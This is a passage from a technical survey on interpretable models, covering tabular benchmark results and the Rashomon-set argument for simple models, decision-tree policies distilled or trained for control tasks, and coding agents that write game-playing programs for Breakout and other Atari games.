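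Elo counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so TabArena also reports improvability. As *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains, this is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is below the given method's error, averaged over datasets. Cheng and colleagues published these ratings in the autumn of 2026:

| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
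| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

On these ratings, LightGBM should beat an EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. The differences in error are smaller. If the lowest error on a typical dataset is 1.00, Kumo-Tabular's is about 1.05, LightGBM's 1.21 and the EBM's 1.26. Kumo-Tabular's error is therefore about 17% lower than the EBM's. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.90, its error is 0.10, and a 17% reduction would raise the AUC to 0.917. The EBM's capability cost would be 0.017/0.417, or about 4%.

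The same arithmetic gives a rough comparison for compact rules. Kumo-Tabular's error is about 13% below LightGBM's. If that also held on Krishnamoorthy's real datasets, the best opaque AUC there would be about 0.921 instead of 0.909, and the capability cost of IAIML-R would rise from 2.2% to about 5%. This extrapolates from one set of tables to another, but it shows how much lower a readable model's capability cost can look when the reference model is older.

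TabArena may also slightly overstate the accuracy of a single EBM. By default, Erickson and colleagues average eight copies of each model, trained on different parts of the data, and the best EBM entry also combines EBMs with several settings. Someone who wanted one set of curves to read would have to give up some of that accuracy.

The published ratings include no single small trees or rule lists. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including a decision tree, on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten columns. An earlier version of TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, the EBM 2.26 and XGBoost 3.30. The decision tree came last at 4.78, behind even linear regression. Ranks do not measure the size of the differences, but the result fits the other evidence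 that small trees do poorly at predicting numbers.

Jia and colleagues also used the foundation model to improve the readable one. They extracted interactions from TabPFN by hiding combinations of columns and recording how its predictions changed, then included the ones that mattered most often in the EBM. The resulting EBM contains no neural network, and it generally predicted better than EBMs with interactions from the standard selection method. In the terms of the previous section, the opaque model reduced the search gap.

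Another approach makes only the last step of a foundation model readable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the final layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in the training rows. A loan officer could see which past applicants influenced a refusal and how much each one counted. The modified models were about as accurate as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. However, the network that computes how similar applicants are remains opaque, so the model falls short of an auditable policy in the same way as a concept-based network.

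### Recidivism and credit

The best-known case of a tiny model matching an opaque one is the prediction of rearrest in Florida. The CORELS rule list quoted earlier has three rules and a default, so it is a tree with four leaves if each rule counts as one test. Rudin reports that, on data from Broward County, the rule list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions, both positive and negative.

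COMPAS may be a weak baseline, since its developers did not fit it to Broward County, but stronger methods also have limited accuracy on these data. In Krishnamoorthy's panel, the recidivism dataset was one of a few hard datasets with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.80, along with those on credit-card default and responses to bank marketing. When accuracy is limited for every method, an opaque model has little room to outperform a transparent one.

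In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to list every sparse tree with near-best accuracy and a maximum depth of four (at most 16 leaves) on several datasets, including one from the credit-scoring company FICO. The FICO and recidivism datasets had more of these trees than cleaner datasets, such as one on car evaluations. The study compared small trees only with each other, so it is weaker evidence than the Florida case, but it suggests that someone who must explain loan refusals would have many small trees to choose from.

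### The Rashomon set

Leo Breiman, a statistician, gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. It comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Semenova and colleagues define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

```
Rashomon set   = all f in F with  error(f) ≤ error(best f in F) + θ
Rashomon ratio = number of models in the Rashomon set / number of models in F
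```

where θ is a small margin, such as one percentage point, and the errors are those on the training data. For classes with infinitely many models, volumes replace the counts.

Suppose a table has ten yes-or-no columns, of which only one is useful. A tree with one question can use any of the ten columns and label its two leaves in four ways, so there are 40 such trees. Only one is good, so the Rashomon ratio is 1/40, or 2.5%. A tree with two levels of questions has 10 × 9 × 9 choices of columns and 16 ways to label its four leaves, which makes 12,960 possible trees. Of the good ones, 81 use the useful column first and assign labels that don't depend on the later answers, and nine use a useless column first and the useful one on both branches. That makes 90 good trees, but the ratio falls to 0.7% because the number of bad trees grows faster with depth than the number of good ones.

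### From noisy outcomes to simple models

Semenova and colleagues use the Rashomon ratio to explain why simple models often do well on data about people. Their argument starts from the noise in such data. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years depends partly on events that court records don't contain, such as whether they find a job.

First, noise increases the variance of a model's errors. If a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the errors of a model with error rate e have variance e(1 − e), which rises as e approaches one half. Flipping each outcome with probability ρ changes the error rate to e + ρ(1 − 2e), which is closer to one half for any model better than guessing.

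Second, higher variance makes training results less reliable. Semenova and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the true Rashomon set, which uses errors on the whole population, satisfies

```
true error − training error ≤ (2/3n)·log(N/δ) + √( (2σ²/n)·log(N/δ) )
```

Here n is the number of training cases, N is the number of models in the set, and σ² is the largest error variance among them. Noise raises σ², which loosens the bound. The actual difference also grew when the researchers added noise to real data, although a looser bound alone does not prove that it would.

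Third, the analyst notices that the model does worse on held-out cases and chooses a simpler one, for example by limiting depth or by regularisation, which penalises complexity during training. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by flipping up to 25% of the outcomes in four datasets, including the recidivism and FICO data. As noise increased, cross-validation selected shallower trees and boosted ensembles with fewer trees.

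Fourth, the simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio, as in the ten-column example. Semenova and colleagues prove this for decision trees under two assumptions: that each leaf of a good tree is clearly more often right than wrong, and that some columns are too uninformative to support a good tree. They also measured the ratio on 19 datasets, using trees and sparse linear models. Since a large share of the models in the simpler class are now good, an even simpler model may also be good.

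### An example with flipped labels

Suppose a court has records of 640 defendants, half of whom were rearrested. One decision tree sorts them into 64 leaves of ten defendants each, and another into four leaves of 160. Each leaf predicts the majority outcome among its defendants. With correct records, the large tree is 95% accurate on new defendants and the small tree 92%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the large tree is 45 percentage points better than guessing. The small tree is 3 points less accurate than the large one, so its capability cost is 3/45, or 6.7%.

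A random quarter of the outcomes in the test data might be wrong. The large tree then agrees with a recorded outcome when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 72.5% of cases. The same calculation gives 71.0% for the small tree. The difference between the trees has halved to 1.5 points, but the large tree's advantage over guessing has also halved, from 45 points to 22.5, so the capability cost is still 6.7%. Random errors in the test labels therefore shrink the accuracy gap between the readable model and the larger one without reducing the capability cost.

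Noise in the training data, by contrast, lowers the large tree's accuracy on correctly recorded outcomes to 88.6%, while the small tree's stays at 92%. In a leaf of ten defendants, each recorded outcome now has a 27.5% chance of contradicting the true majority. If a coin toss settles ties, about 7.1% of such leaves end up predicting the true minority outcome. This almost never happens in a leaf of 160.

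| Where a quarter of outcomes are wrong | 64-leaf tree | 4-leaf tree | Cost of the small tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 95.0% | 92.0% | 6.7% |
| Test data only | 72.5% | 71.0% | 6.7% |
| Training and test data | 69.3% | 71.0% | −9% |

An analyst who compared the two trees on held-out records would correctly choose the small one. The example understates the large tree's disadvantage because it assumes that noise does not affect which questions the trees contain. A real training algorithm would also choose some bad questions near the bottom of the large tree, where it has few cases to base the choice on.

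Noisy outcomes favour simple models only when data are scarce relative to the complexity of the alternative. With 6,400 defendants, each leaf of the large tree would hold 100 people, noise would almost never reverse a majority, and the large tree would again do better. The bound in the second step also depends on the amount of data, since n is in the denominator of both terms.

### Where the noise argument fails

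A large Rashomon set makes a simple accurate model likely but does not guarantee one. Suppose an outcome is positive exactly when an odd number of ten yes-or-no columns are "yes". Any tree that predicts this perfectly must test all ten columns on every branch, so it needs 1,024 leaves. A tree can test the columns in any order, so there are more than three million perfect trees, but none of them is small.

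*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) proves that a simple model exists, but the proof requires added assumptions, chiefly that simple models can closely approximate the more complicated ones in the class. These assumptions are hard to check on real data, so the paper suggests running several different learning algorithms as a practical test. If their scores are similar, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for a simple model is probably worthwhile. By this test, a dataset on which a foundation model clearly beats everything else is a poor candidate for such a search.

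Foundation models also weaken the wider conclusion of Semenova and colleagues (2023), who called it a false premise that black boxes are likely to be more accurate on noisy, high-stakes data. Their argument relies on complex models overfitting when data are scarce, yet Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models excel on smaller datasets. A plausible reason is that these models have already been trained on many other tables, so a few wrong labels affect their predictions less. The noise argument explains why a small tree can match a large tree or a boosted ensemble trained on the same rows, but it gives less reason to expect a small tree to match a model that has also learned from other tables.

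The argument does not apply to tasks with little noise, such as recognising objects in photographs. A clear photograph of a dog contains nearly everything needed to identify the dog, but the rule connecting pixels to dogs is complicated. A simpler model would therefore lose accuracy without any compensating reduction in overfitting to noise. Some image collections contain many wrong labels, but people can correct those by looking at the pictures, whereas they cannot check in advance whether a defendant will be rearrested next year.

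The 2023 paper has a bound that makes the contrast concrete. Take the distinct sets of predictions that near-best models make on the training data. The average share of cases on which two of them differ is at most

```
2(L + θ)(1 − (L + θ)) + 2θ
```

where L is the best model's training error. With θ at one percentage point, the limit is about 47% for a recidivism model that is wrong a third of the time, and about 6% for an image classifier that is wrong 1% of the time. The near-best image classifiers must agree almost everywhere, so a readable model could join them only by reproducing nearly all of the same predictions.

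### The time it takes to find a sparse model

Even when a good sparse model exists, it can be hard to find. Finding an optimal sparse tree, rule list or point score is generally NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. Ordinary tree-growing software avoids this problem with a greedy method that chooses the best next split without revising earlier ones.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that GOSDT, an algorithm that looks for provably optimal sparse trees, took about 100 times as long to train as the greedy method. Its trees had far fewer nodes, which made them easier to read, but their accuracy was comparable or very slightly lower. Symbolic regression used the full 300 seconds allowed for each final training run, and longer runs on a sample of datasets did not improve its predictions.

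Compact models vary in how long they take to train. In Krishnamoorthy's tests, choosing settings took an average of seven seconds for IAIML-R and 126 for RuleFit, compared with 21 for the EBM and about eight for XGBoost or LightGBM. Two minutes of computation matters little for a bail or credit model that will be used for years. Training time matters more when an organisation retrains a model every hour, or when a table has so many columns that an exact search cannot finish. Training small trees to control something is harder still, because each action changes which situations the tree will face next.

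## Small decision trees for control tasks

Researchers train control trees mainly by distilling a high-performing neural network into a tree or by adjusting the tree itself to increase its return.

### Copying an expert

The simplest kind of distillation runs the network (the expert), records each state and the action the network chose, and fits a tree to these pairs with ordinary tree-growing software. The resulting tree often fails because it eventually makes a small mistake and reaches a state the expert never visited, and the training data don't show how to recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on how quickly such errors can build up. If a copy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, it makes at most εT² expected mistakes over T steps. For ε =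 0.1% and T = 200, the limit is 40 mistakes, whereas the expected number would be 0.2 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes.

Their solution is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which gathers data from the states that the copy reaches:

1. Run the expert and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a tree to the recorded pairs.
3. Let the tree control the system and record the states it reaches.
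4. Look up what the expert would have done in those states, and add these pairs to the data.
5. Fit a new tree to all the data so far and go back to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds, the user keeps the tree that performed best in tests. The limit on the tree's extra losses is now roughly uεT, where ε is the error rate on the collected states, T is the length of the task, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the losses if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly from any mistake, u is small and the limit grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can end the game, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

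### VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive:

```
weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)
```

VIPER follows the steps of DAgger but resamples the data before fitting each tree, in proportion to a weight for each state. The weight is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a), where V(s) is the return if the expert acts from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the return if the first action is a and the expert acts from then on. Suppose the pole in CartPole is upright, and the expert would earn 300 more points after the correct push and 299 after the wrong one, for a weight of 1. If the pole is about to fall, the correct push might still lead to 300 points and the wrong one to 5, for a weight of 295.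 The second state would then appear 295 times as often as the first in the resampled data.

Bastani and colleagues give an example in which the policy that copies the expert more closely earns less. A corridor has a slightly smaller prize at the right-hand end and a large prize just below the second-to-last position on the left. The expert walks left and then turns down to collect the large prize. If the only available policies are "always go left" and "always go right", going left agrees with the expert everywhere except at the turn but earns nothing, while going right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly as much as the expert. A method that counts disagreements would choose going left, while VIPER's measure of error favours going right.

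In the original tests on Atari Pong, the trees received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of pixels. The expert, a deep Q-network, won every game 21–0. The table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached each score. The capability costs are calculated on the assumption that random play loses every point.

| Score | Capability cost | Leaves with VIPER | Leaves with DAgger |
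|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (an even match) | 50% | 16 | 64 |
| 20 | 2% | 64 | 1,730 |
| 21 | 0% | 385 | 3,984 |

Eliminating the last 2% of the performance loss therefore required a VIPER tree six times as large, which was too big to read as a whole. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes, or about 4,900 leaves, and earned 4,014 points, compared with 4,189 for the network.

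Later experiments cast doubt on whether the weighting made the trees smaller. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that weighted and unweighted trees of the same size performed about equally well on Pong. They suggest several possible reasons, including that their trees used a different kind of test and that they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth.

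### What VIPER's trees made it possible to prove

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because a computer can check them. Their most complete proof was for a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. A tree with 16 leaves scored perfectly in 50 test games. To prove that it would never lose, they had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always travels upwards again within 40 steps. The tree and the game's physics both divide the possible states into regions with linear rules, so the claim becomes a long formula of linear inequalities. They gave this formula to Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples.

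Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced the failure to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added one test at the top of the tree to handle it. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses as long as the ball's vertical speed stays above a set minimum. Each check took less than five seconds. The neural network did not fail in this case, but the researchers had no way to know whether it failed in others.

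The CartPole proof covers much less. A tree with one test and two leaves kept the pole up for all 200 steps, but Bastani and colleagues proved this with Z3 for only the first ten, using a linear approximation of the physics. They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle back to rest after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, despite their perfect scores, because the reward only required the pole to stay up. The researchers had to train a new tree to copy a classical controller designed for stability.

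No equations were available for Atari Pong, so only robustness could be checked, which is how far the inputs can change before the action does. Checking the decision tree took under three seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

### Why the best copy may be a poor policy

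In the frozen-lake example described earlier, a small tree wasted leaves on parts of the map that it never reached. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, give a case small enough to work through by hand. A player moves around four cells:

```
top left       top right
bottom left    GOAL
```

Every action taken in the goal cell earns one point, and the player stays there. All other actions earn nothing. A tree with one test solves the task:

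```
if in the left column:  go right
otherwise:              go down
```

From the top left, the player goes right and then down. From either of the other two cells, the player reaches the goal in one move. If each starting cell is equally likely and the discount factor is 0.99, the tree's expected return is 99.0, the highest any policy can achieve, so the representation gap is zero.

Copying an expert can fail to produce this tree. All four moves are equally good in the goal cell, so the expert's choice there depends on how its software breaks ties. If the software always takes the first tied action in its list, the expert usually goes left there. It then uses three actions, and a tree with two leaves can copy only two of them. The copy may be "right in the left column, otherwise left", which sends a player who starts in the top row back and forth forever. That tree's return is 49.75, about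 half the maximum, even though the expert was perfect. Kohler and colleagues found that both DAgger and VIPER produced the best tree more often when the expert broke ties at random, and VIPER then did so almost every time.

### Training a tree on reward

Training the tree on its own return avoids this problem but creates another. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the result changes when a weight changes slightly. Moving a threshold slightly in a decision tree usually changes none of the recorded actions, until at some point one switches to a different action. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move the threshold.

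DTPO, a method Vos and Verwer published in 2024, handles this by growing a new tree in every round. It starts from a single leaf that gives all actions equal probability. In each round, the current tree controls the system for 10,000 steps, and a neural network, used only during training, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. The algorithm calculates slightly better action probabilities for each recorded state, then fits a new tree to them. It keeps the new tree only if the tree improves the training objective. Every ten rounds, it also tests a version of the tree that always takes the most probable action, and after 1,500 rounds it returns the best of these versions.

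Vos and Verwer compared two decision-tree methods, DTPO and VIPER, with two neural methods, DQN and PPO, on 17 tasks. Each tree had at most 16 leaves. The better of the two trees beat both neural methods on four tasks, shown in the first four rows below. The figures are average returns over three training runs.

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
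| XOR | 997 | 1,000 | 997 | 488 |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Rebooting computers, network 1 | 1,709 | 1,610 | 1,708 | 1,676 |
| Inventory management | 9,659 | 8,606 | 9,658 | 10,153 |
| 3D navigation | 0.0 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| CartPole swing-up | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |

All four wins are within about one standard error, so they are better described as ties. Two other tasks were tied to two decimal places, and a network did better on the remaining 11. On seven of those, the best tree's return was within 8% of the best network's. The gaps were larger in tic-tac-toe and in the physical tasks pendulum, swing-up and Acrobot. In Acrobot, a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line, which took the best tree about 85 steps and the best network 66. These percentages use raw returns,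 so they understate the capability cost on tasks where random play already earns a lot.

VIPER's results closely follow those of the deep Q-network it copies. In 3D navigation the network learned nothing, so VIPER's tree had nothing useful to copy and scored zero. DTPO, which doesn't rely on an expert, scored 49.3. But DTPO did badly on the larger frozen lakes, where the only reward comes at the end of a long walk that an untrained tree rarely completes. On the 12×12 lake, it scored 0.15 and VIPER scored 0.62. Someone who can run both methods and keep the better tree will therefore lose less capability than with either method alone.

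The number of leaves needed also depends on the task. In the best of six runs, 4 leaves were enough for near-optimal returns on CartPole, 8 on the smallest frozen lake and 16 on the pendulum. Swing-up, in which the pole starts hanging below the cart, needed 64 to 128. Vos and Verwer print a swing-up tree trained with a limit of 32 leaves and say it may be too large to understand completely. Parts of it are still readable. For example, when the cart is far to the left, the tree pushes it back to the right unless the pole is about to fall to the left, and it does the reverse when the cart is far to the right.

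Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) solve the gradient problem differently in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. In their method, SYMPOL, each node stores a score and a threshold for every input. When the tree acts, each node tests only its highest-scoring input and sends the case either left or right. When the algorithm calculates gradients, it replaces this sharp step with a smooth curve, so that every score and threshold has a usable gradient. Standard PPO can then train the tree as it trains a neural network.

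Earlier methods used soft trees, in which a case goes partly left and partly right at every node. These are easy to train, but people can read them only after they are converted into ordinary trees, and the conversion often makes performance collapse. When Vos and Verwer tried one such method in 2023, the converted trees did no better than random play. SYMPOL needs no conversion because PPO directly trains the tree that people read. Marton and colleagues describe this as having no information loss, but that refers only to the conversion, and a SYMPOL tree can still score below a neural network.

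Training was unstable at first, because a change to the top test reroutes every case below it. Marton and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting more experience between updates as training went on and by averaging gradients over larger batches. The final trees averaged about 50 nodes. Marton and colleagues report returns comparable to those of neural networks in most environments and higher in environments with categorical inputs. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) places SYMPOL consistently among the best readable methods, with especially clear advantages on LunarLander and a version of the pendulum task.

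### Growing a tree one question at a time

DTPO and SYMPOL both need a limit on tree size before training starts. In 2021, Nicholay Topin and colleagues proposed a method in which the tree's size is learned during training, because building the tree is part of the task. At each step, the learner either asks a question about the state, such as "is x at most 1?", or takes a real action. It sees only the bounds on the state that its questions have established, and these reset after every real action. A policy that depends only on the bounds is a decision tree, in which the questions are the tests and the real actions are the leaves. A small reward or penalty for each question controls how large the tree grows.

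Kohler, Akrour and Preux argue that this method usually fails because the learner has to act on partial information. If it could see the state, it would need no questions, and the result would not be a tree. Before the first question, the learner cannot tell the grid's four cells apart. Moving right is good from the bottom left but useless from the top right, so the learner can only estimate the move's average value over the cells it happens to visit. That average changes whenever any other part of the policy does. Finding the best policy under these conditions is NP-hard in general, even when the rules of the environment are fully known.

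They tested the idea on the four-cell grid by running Q-learning, a table-based relative of DQN, with many different settings for a million steps each. It found the one-test tree in only 3% of runs. When they let it observe which cell it was in, it found the best policy in 50% of runs. Many of the settings were clearly poor, since even the easier version failed half the time, but choosing settings was equally difficult for both versions.

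The most common result was a tree with no tests, which always moves in the same direction. A player who always goes right never reaches the goal from the top row, so this policy's expected return is 49.75. The search gap is about 49 points, even though the task has no representation gap. A player who moved at random would eventually reach the goal from any cell and earn about 95.

In a second experiment, Kohler and colleagues removed the partial information in a different way, by turning a small classification problem into a control task. The learner is given one of four points and may ask about its coordinates before naming its colour. The next point is random whatever the learner does, so every point within the current bounds is equally likely under any policy, and the estimated averages no longer shift during training. The learner still had to build a tree out of questions, but the same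 kind of algorithm now consistently found the best one. This is good evidence that partial information, rather than tree-building itself, causes most of the failures, although both tasks are tiny.

They also repeated Topin's CartPole experiment, limiting trees to a depth of two tests. The maximum score was 200. The best version of the question-asking method averaged 139. Its best tree scored 175, but the tree it produced most often scored 12 because it always pushed the cart in the same direction. A typical tree copied from a neural network scored 185, and the best scored 200.

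This explanation does not apply to DTPO or SYMPOL, which have access to the full state during training. Their failures have other causes, such as rewards that are too rare or a poor early choice of tests. Kohler and colleagues recommend research on imitation or on trees whose structure is fixed in advance.

### Atari trees that a person can edit

INTERPRETER, a 2024 distillation method by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, lets each test in a decision tree use the difference between two inputs. In Pong, one test can check whether the ball is above the paddle. An ordinary tree has to approximate this with a series of tests on single inputs, such as "is the ball above 50?" followed by "is the paddle below 50?". On the Atari games, ordinary trees never came close to the neural experts, even with many nodes. Much of their performance loss therefore came from the limited tests they could use, and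 better tests could remove it.

The game Seaquest has 172 inputs, and the 14,706 possible differences between pairs of them are too many for the computer's memory. INTERPRETER first discards inputs that never change, which leaves 54 inputs and 1,431 differences. It then copies the expert with DAgger or VIPER's weighted version of DAgger, and prints the best tree as a Python program.

With 64 nodes, or about 32 leaves, the programs matched or beat the neural experts on six of eight Atari games. They could not match the expert at Tennis. The Atari programs received object positions instead of pixels. Among the simulated robots, the programs matched the experts on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper, which must keep their balance.

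Kohler and colleagues then edited some of the programs by hand. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine and is supposed to rescue divers, but the points come from shooting enemies. The expert and the tree both learned to ignore the divers. The researchers added one line at the top of the program to send the submarine up whenever it has a diver on board. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

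The Pong program had a less visible fault. One of its six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The two heights are almost perfectly correlated in the normal game, so the error did not affect the score. Performance dropped in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Replacing one variable name fixed this without retraining or hurting performance in the original game. Such a repair requires someone to notice the suspicious variable, which is far easier in a program with six tests than in one with several hundred.

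Tennis needed a larger change. Players switch ends during a match, and good play differs between them. Kohler and colleagues trained one 32-node program for each end and wrote a short rule that chooses between the programs. The combination outperformed a single 64-node program, so at least part of the loss in Tennis was a search gap.

An exact copy can also be harder to read than the original. INTERPRETER distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize into a tree that always gave the same dose as the rule. The rule applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The tree's first test subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen and checks whether the result is below −17.5. The calculation works, but an amount of nitrogen minus a number of days has no meaning to a farmer.

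### Pruning large trees

When a small tree is hard to train directly, another option is to train a large one and prune it. Ringer and Tokic did this for ten tasks, first distilling networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. The table shows average returns on eight of the tasks before pruning.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
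| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous thrust | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On LunarLander the tree did better than the network it copied, which Ringer and Tokic think may be because the network had overfitted. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d the trees lost around half of the return. The HalfCheetah tree had a higher return than VIPER's did in 2018, but the network's return had risen much more, so the gap grew from 4% to 44% of the network's return. This result is also hard to reconcile with INTERPRETER's, because Ringer and Tokic used the same distillation procedure. They suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few, but INTERPRETER reportedly matched its expert on the same robot with far smaller trees.

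Their most successful pruning method counts how often the policy visits each node and removes a batch of the least-visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree to measure its return. If the return has fallen too far, the method restores the batch, splits it in half and tries each half separately to find which nodes it can remove. On most tasks, returns declined slowly and then sharply as more nodes were removed.

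In the continuous version of LunarLander, return fell less steadily as the tree shrank. The full tree achieved 90% of the network's return, the 116-leaf tree 52%, and the 32-leaf tree 78%. Some of this difference is probably noise, because returns varied widely between landings, with standard deviations of roughly 90 to 165 points.

Pruning by visits can also make a policy less safe. Ringer and Tokic found that some rarely visited nodes were crucial to the return, so their method checks how each cut affects the average return. But removing a branch that handles an emergency once in 10,000 runs would hardly change that average, so the cut could pass the check.

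## Policies written as programs

Decision trees lose some performance because each test can do so little. INTERPRETER's trees improved when a test could subtract one input from another. Source code removes almost all such restrictions, since a program can do any arithmetic, remember earlier inputs and define its own functions. The representation gap should therefore be small on many tasks. The search gap could still be large, because the number of possible programs is enormous and few of them are good.

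Abhinav Verma and colleagues made an early attempt at this search in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They trained a neural policy, then used it to guide a search for a program that behaved similarly, written in a small language they had designed for the purpose. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two obstacles to such methods: designing a language takes a lot of work, and the number of candidate programs grows very quickly as they get longer. With ten building blocks and 20 places to put them, there are 10²⁰ possible programs, and there is no gradient to guide the search. A smaller language makes the search easier, but it may be unable to express a good policy that its designers did not anticipate.

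### How a coding agent improves a policy

In recent work, a language model proposes the programs. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and read their output. It has learned from a great deal of existing code, so its proposals are usually sensible programs in an ordinary language such as Python. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, report that none of the controllers in their 360 Atari episodes crashed. The details vary, but a thorough agent works roughly like this:

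1. Try each action and record how the inputs change.
2. Write code that extracts useful quantities, such as the ball's position and speed.
3. Write a policy and run complete games with it.
4. Read the logs and inspect replays to find out why the policy fails.
5. Edit the policy and test it again.
6. Keep the edit if the score improves, then simplify the code as far as possible without lowering the score.

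The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. The finished program runs without the model, so an organisation could deploy the program instead of the model.

How well a program plays depends heavily on the feedback the language model gets while improving it. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a language model improve a Pong program using only fragments of play, each at most 400 steps long, and the score stalled at 7 out of 21. When they also described the result of a full game in words, the program reached 21. MLES, the method in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, gives the model pictures of how each program behaved. On new tracks in a car-racing game, its programs averaged 96.4 out of 100, versus 79.3 for the same kind of search without pictures.

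Even with good feedback, most edits do not help. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, 72% of Atari episodes scored below the best program already found in the same run. The method therefore has to save the best version rather than the latest one.

### Breakout

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) records this process in unusual detail. Weng maintains software that runs game environments and wanted a way to test it that took little compute and didn't need a neural network. The agent was Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and one of the first tasks was Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. The highest possible score is 864.

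The agent first worked out which actions move the paddle left and right, and which of the console's 128 bytes of memory hold the positions. Its first policy predicted where the ball would come down and scored 99. A later version scored 387 and returned the ball reliably, but the ball had settled into a loop in which it hit no new bricks. Someone tuning the program by hand might have kept working on the accuracy of the returns. The replay and the last few dozen steps of the log led the agent to the loop instead, and three further changes took the score to the maximum:

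| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,024 steps without a point, aim up to 12 pixels to one side, so that the ball leaves its loop | 387 | 507 |
| When the ball is fast and low, aim three steps ahead of it instead of six | 507 | 839 |
| Once the first wall is gone, reduce the sideways aim as the ball gets close, and correct for a one-step delay in the paddle | 839 | 864 |

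Many of the agent's edits made no difference, but its final program scored 864 in all three test games. No policy can score higher, so the capability cost on Breakout is at most zero against any opaque model. A year earlier, Kuang and colleagues' Breakout program scored 353 and a PPO network scored 443, a capability cost of about 20%. That entire cost was a search gap if the size budget allows a program as long as Weng's.

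The agent then replaced the code that read the console's memory with code that finds the ball, paddle and bricks by their colours on the screen. This version scored 864 after another 14,504 steps of play. Weng points out that the agent needed these steps only to switch inputs, since it had already worked out the strategy.

### Fifty-seven Atari games

A single game could be a lucky choice, so Weng ran the same procedure on 57 Atari games without human help. For each game, three agents worked from screen images and three from the console's memory, for a total of 342 runs. The agents could not train a neural network or read the game's source code, and they had to count every step of play they used for testing.

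The references were two PPO implementations, PPO2 and CleanRL. The table gives median human-normalised scores over the 57 games and the capability costs calculated from them. The first two rows compare the code after 9.7 million steps with PPO after 10 million. The last two rows use scores from the end of the runs.

| Which programs count | Code | PPO2 | CleanRL | Cost against PPO2 | Cost against CleanRL |
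|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that read memory | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 33% | 36% |
| Those that read images | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 8% | 12% |
| The better input for each game | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.98 | −4% | 15% |
| The best single run for each game | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.98 | −48% | −20% |

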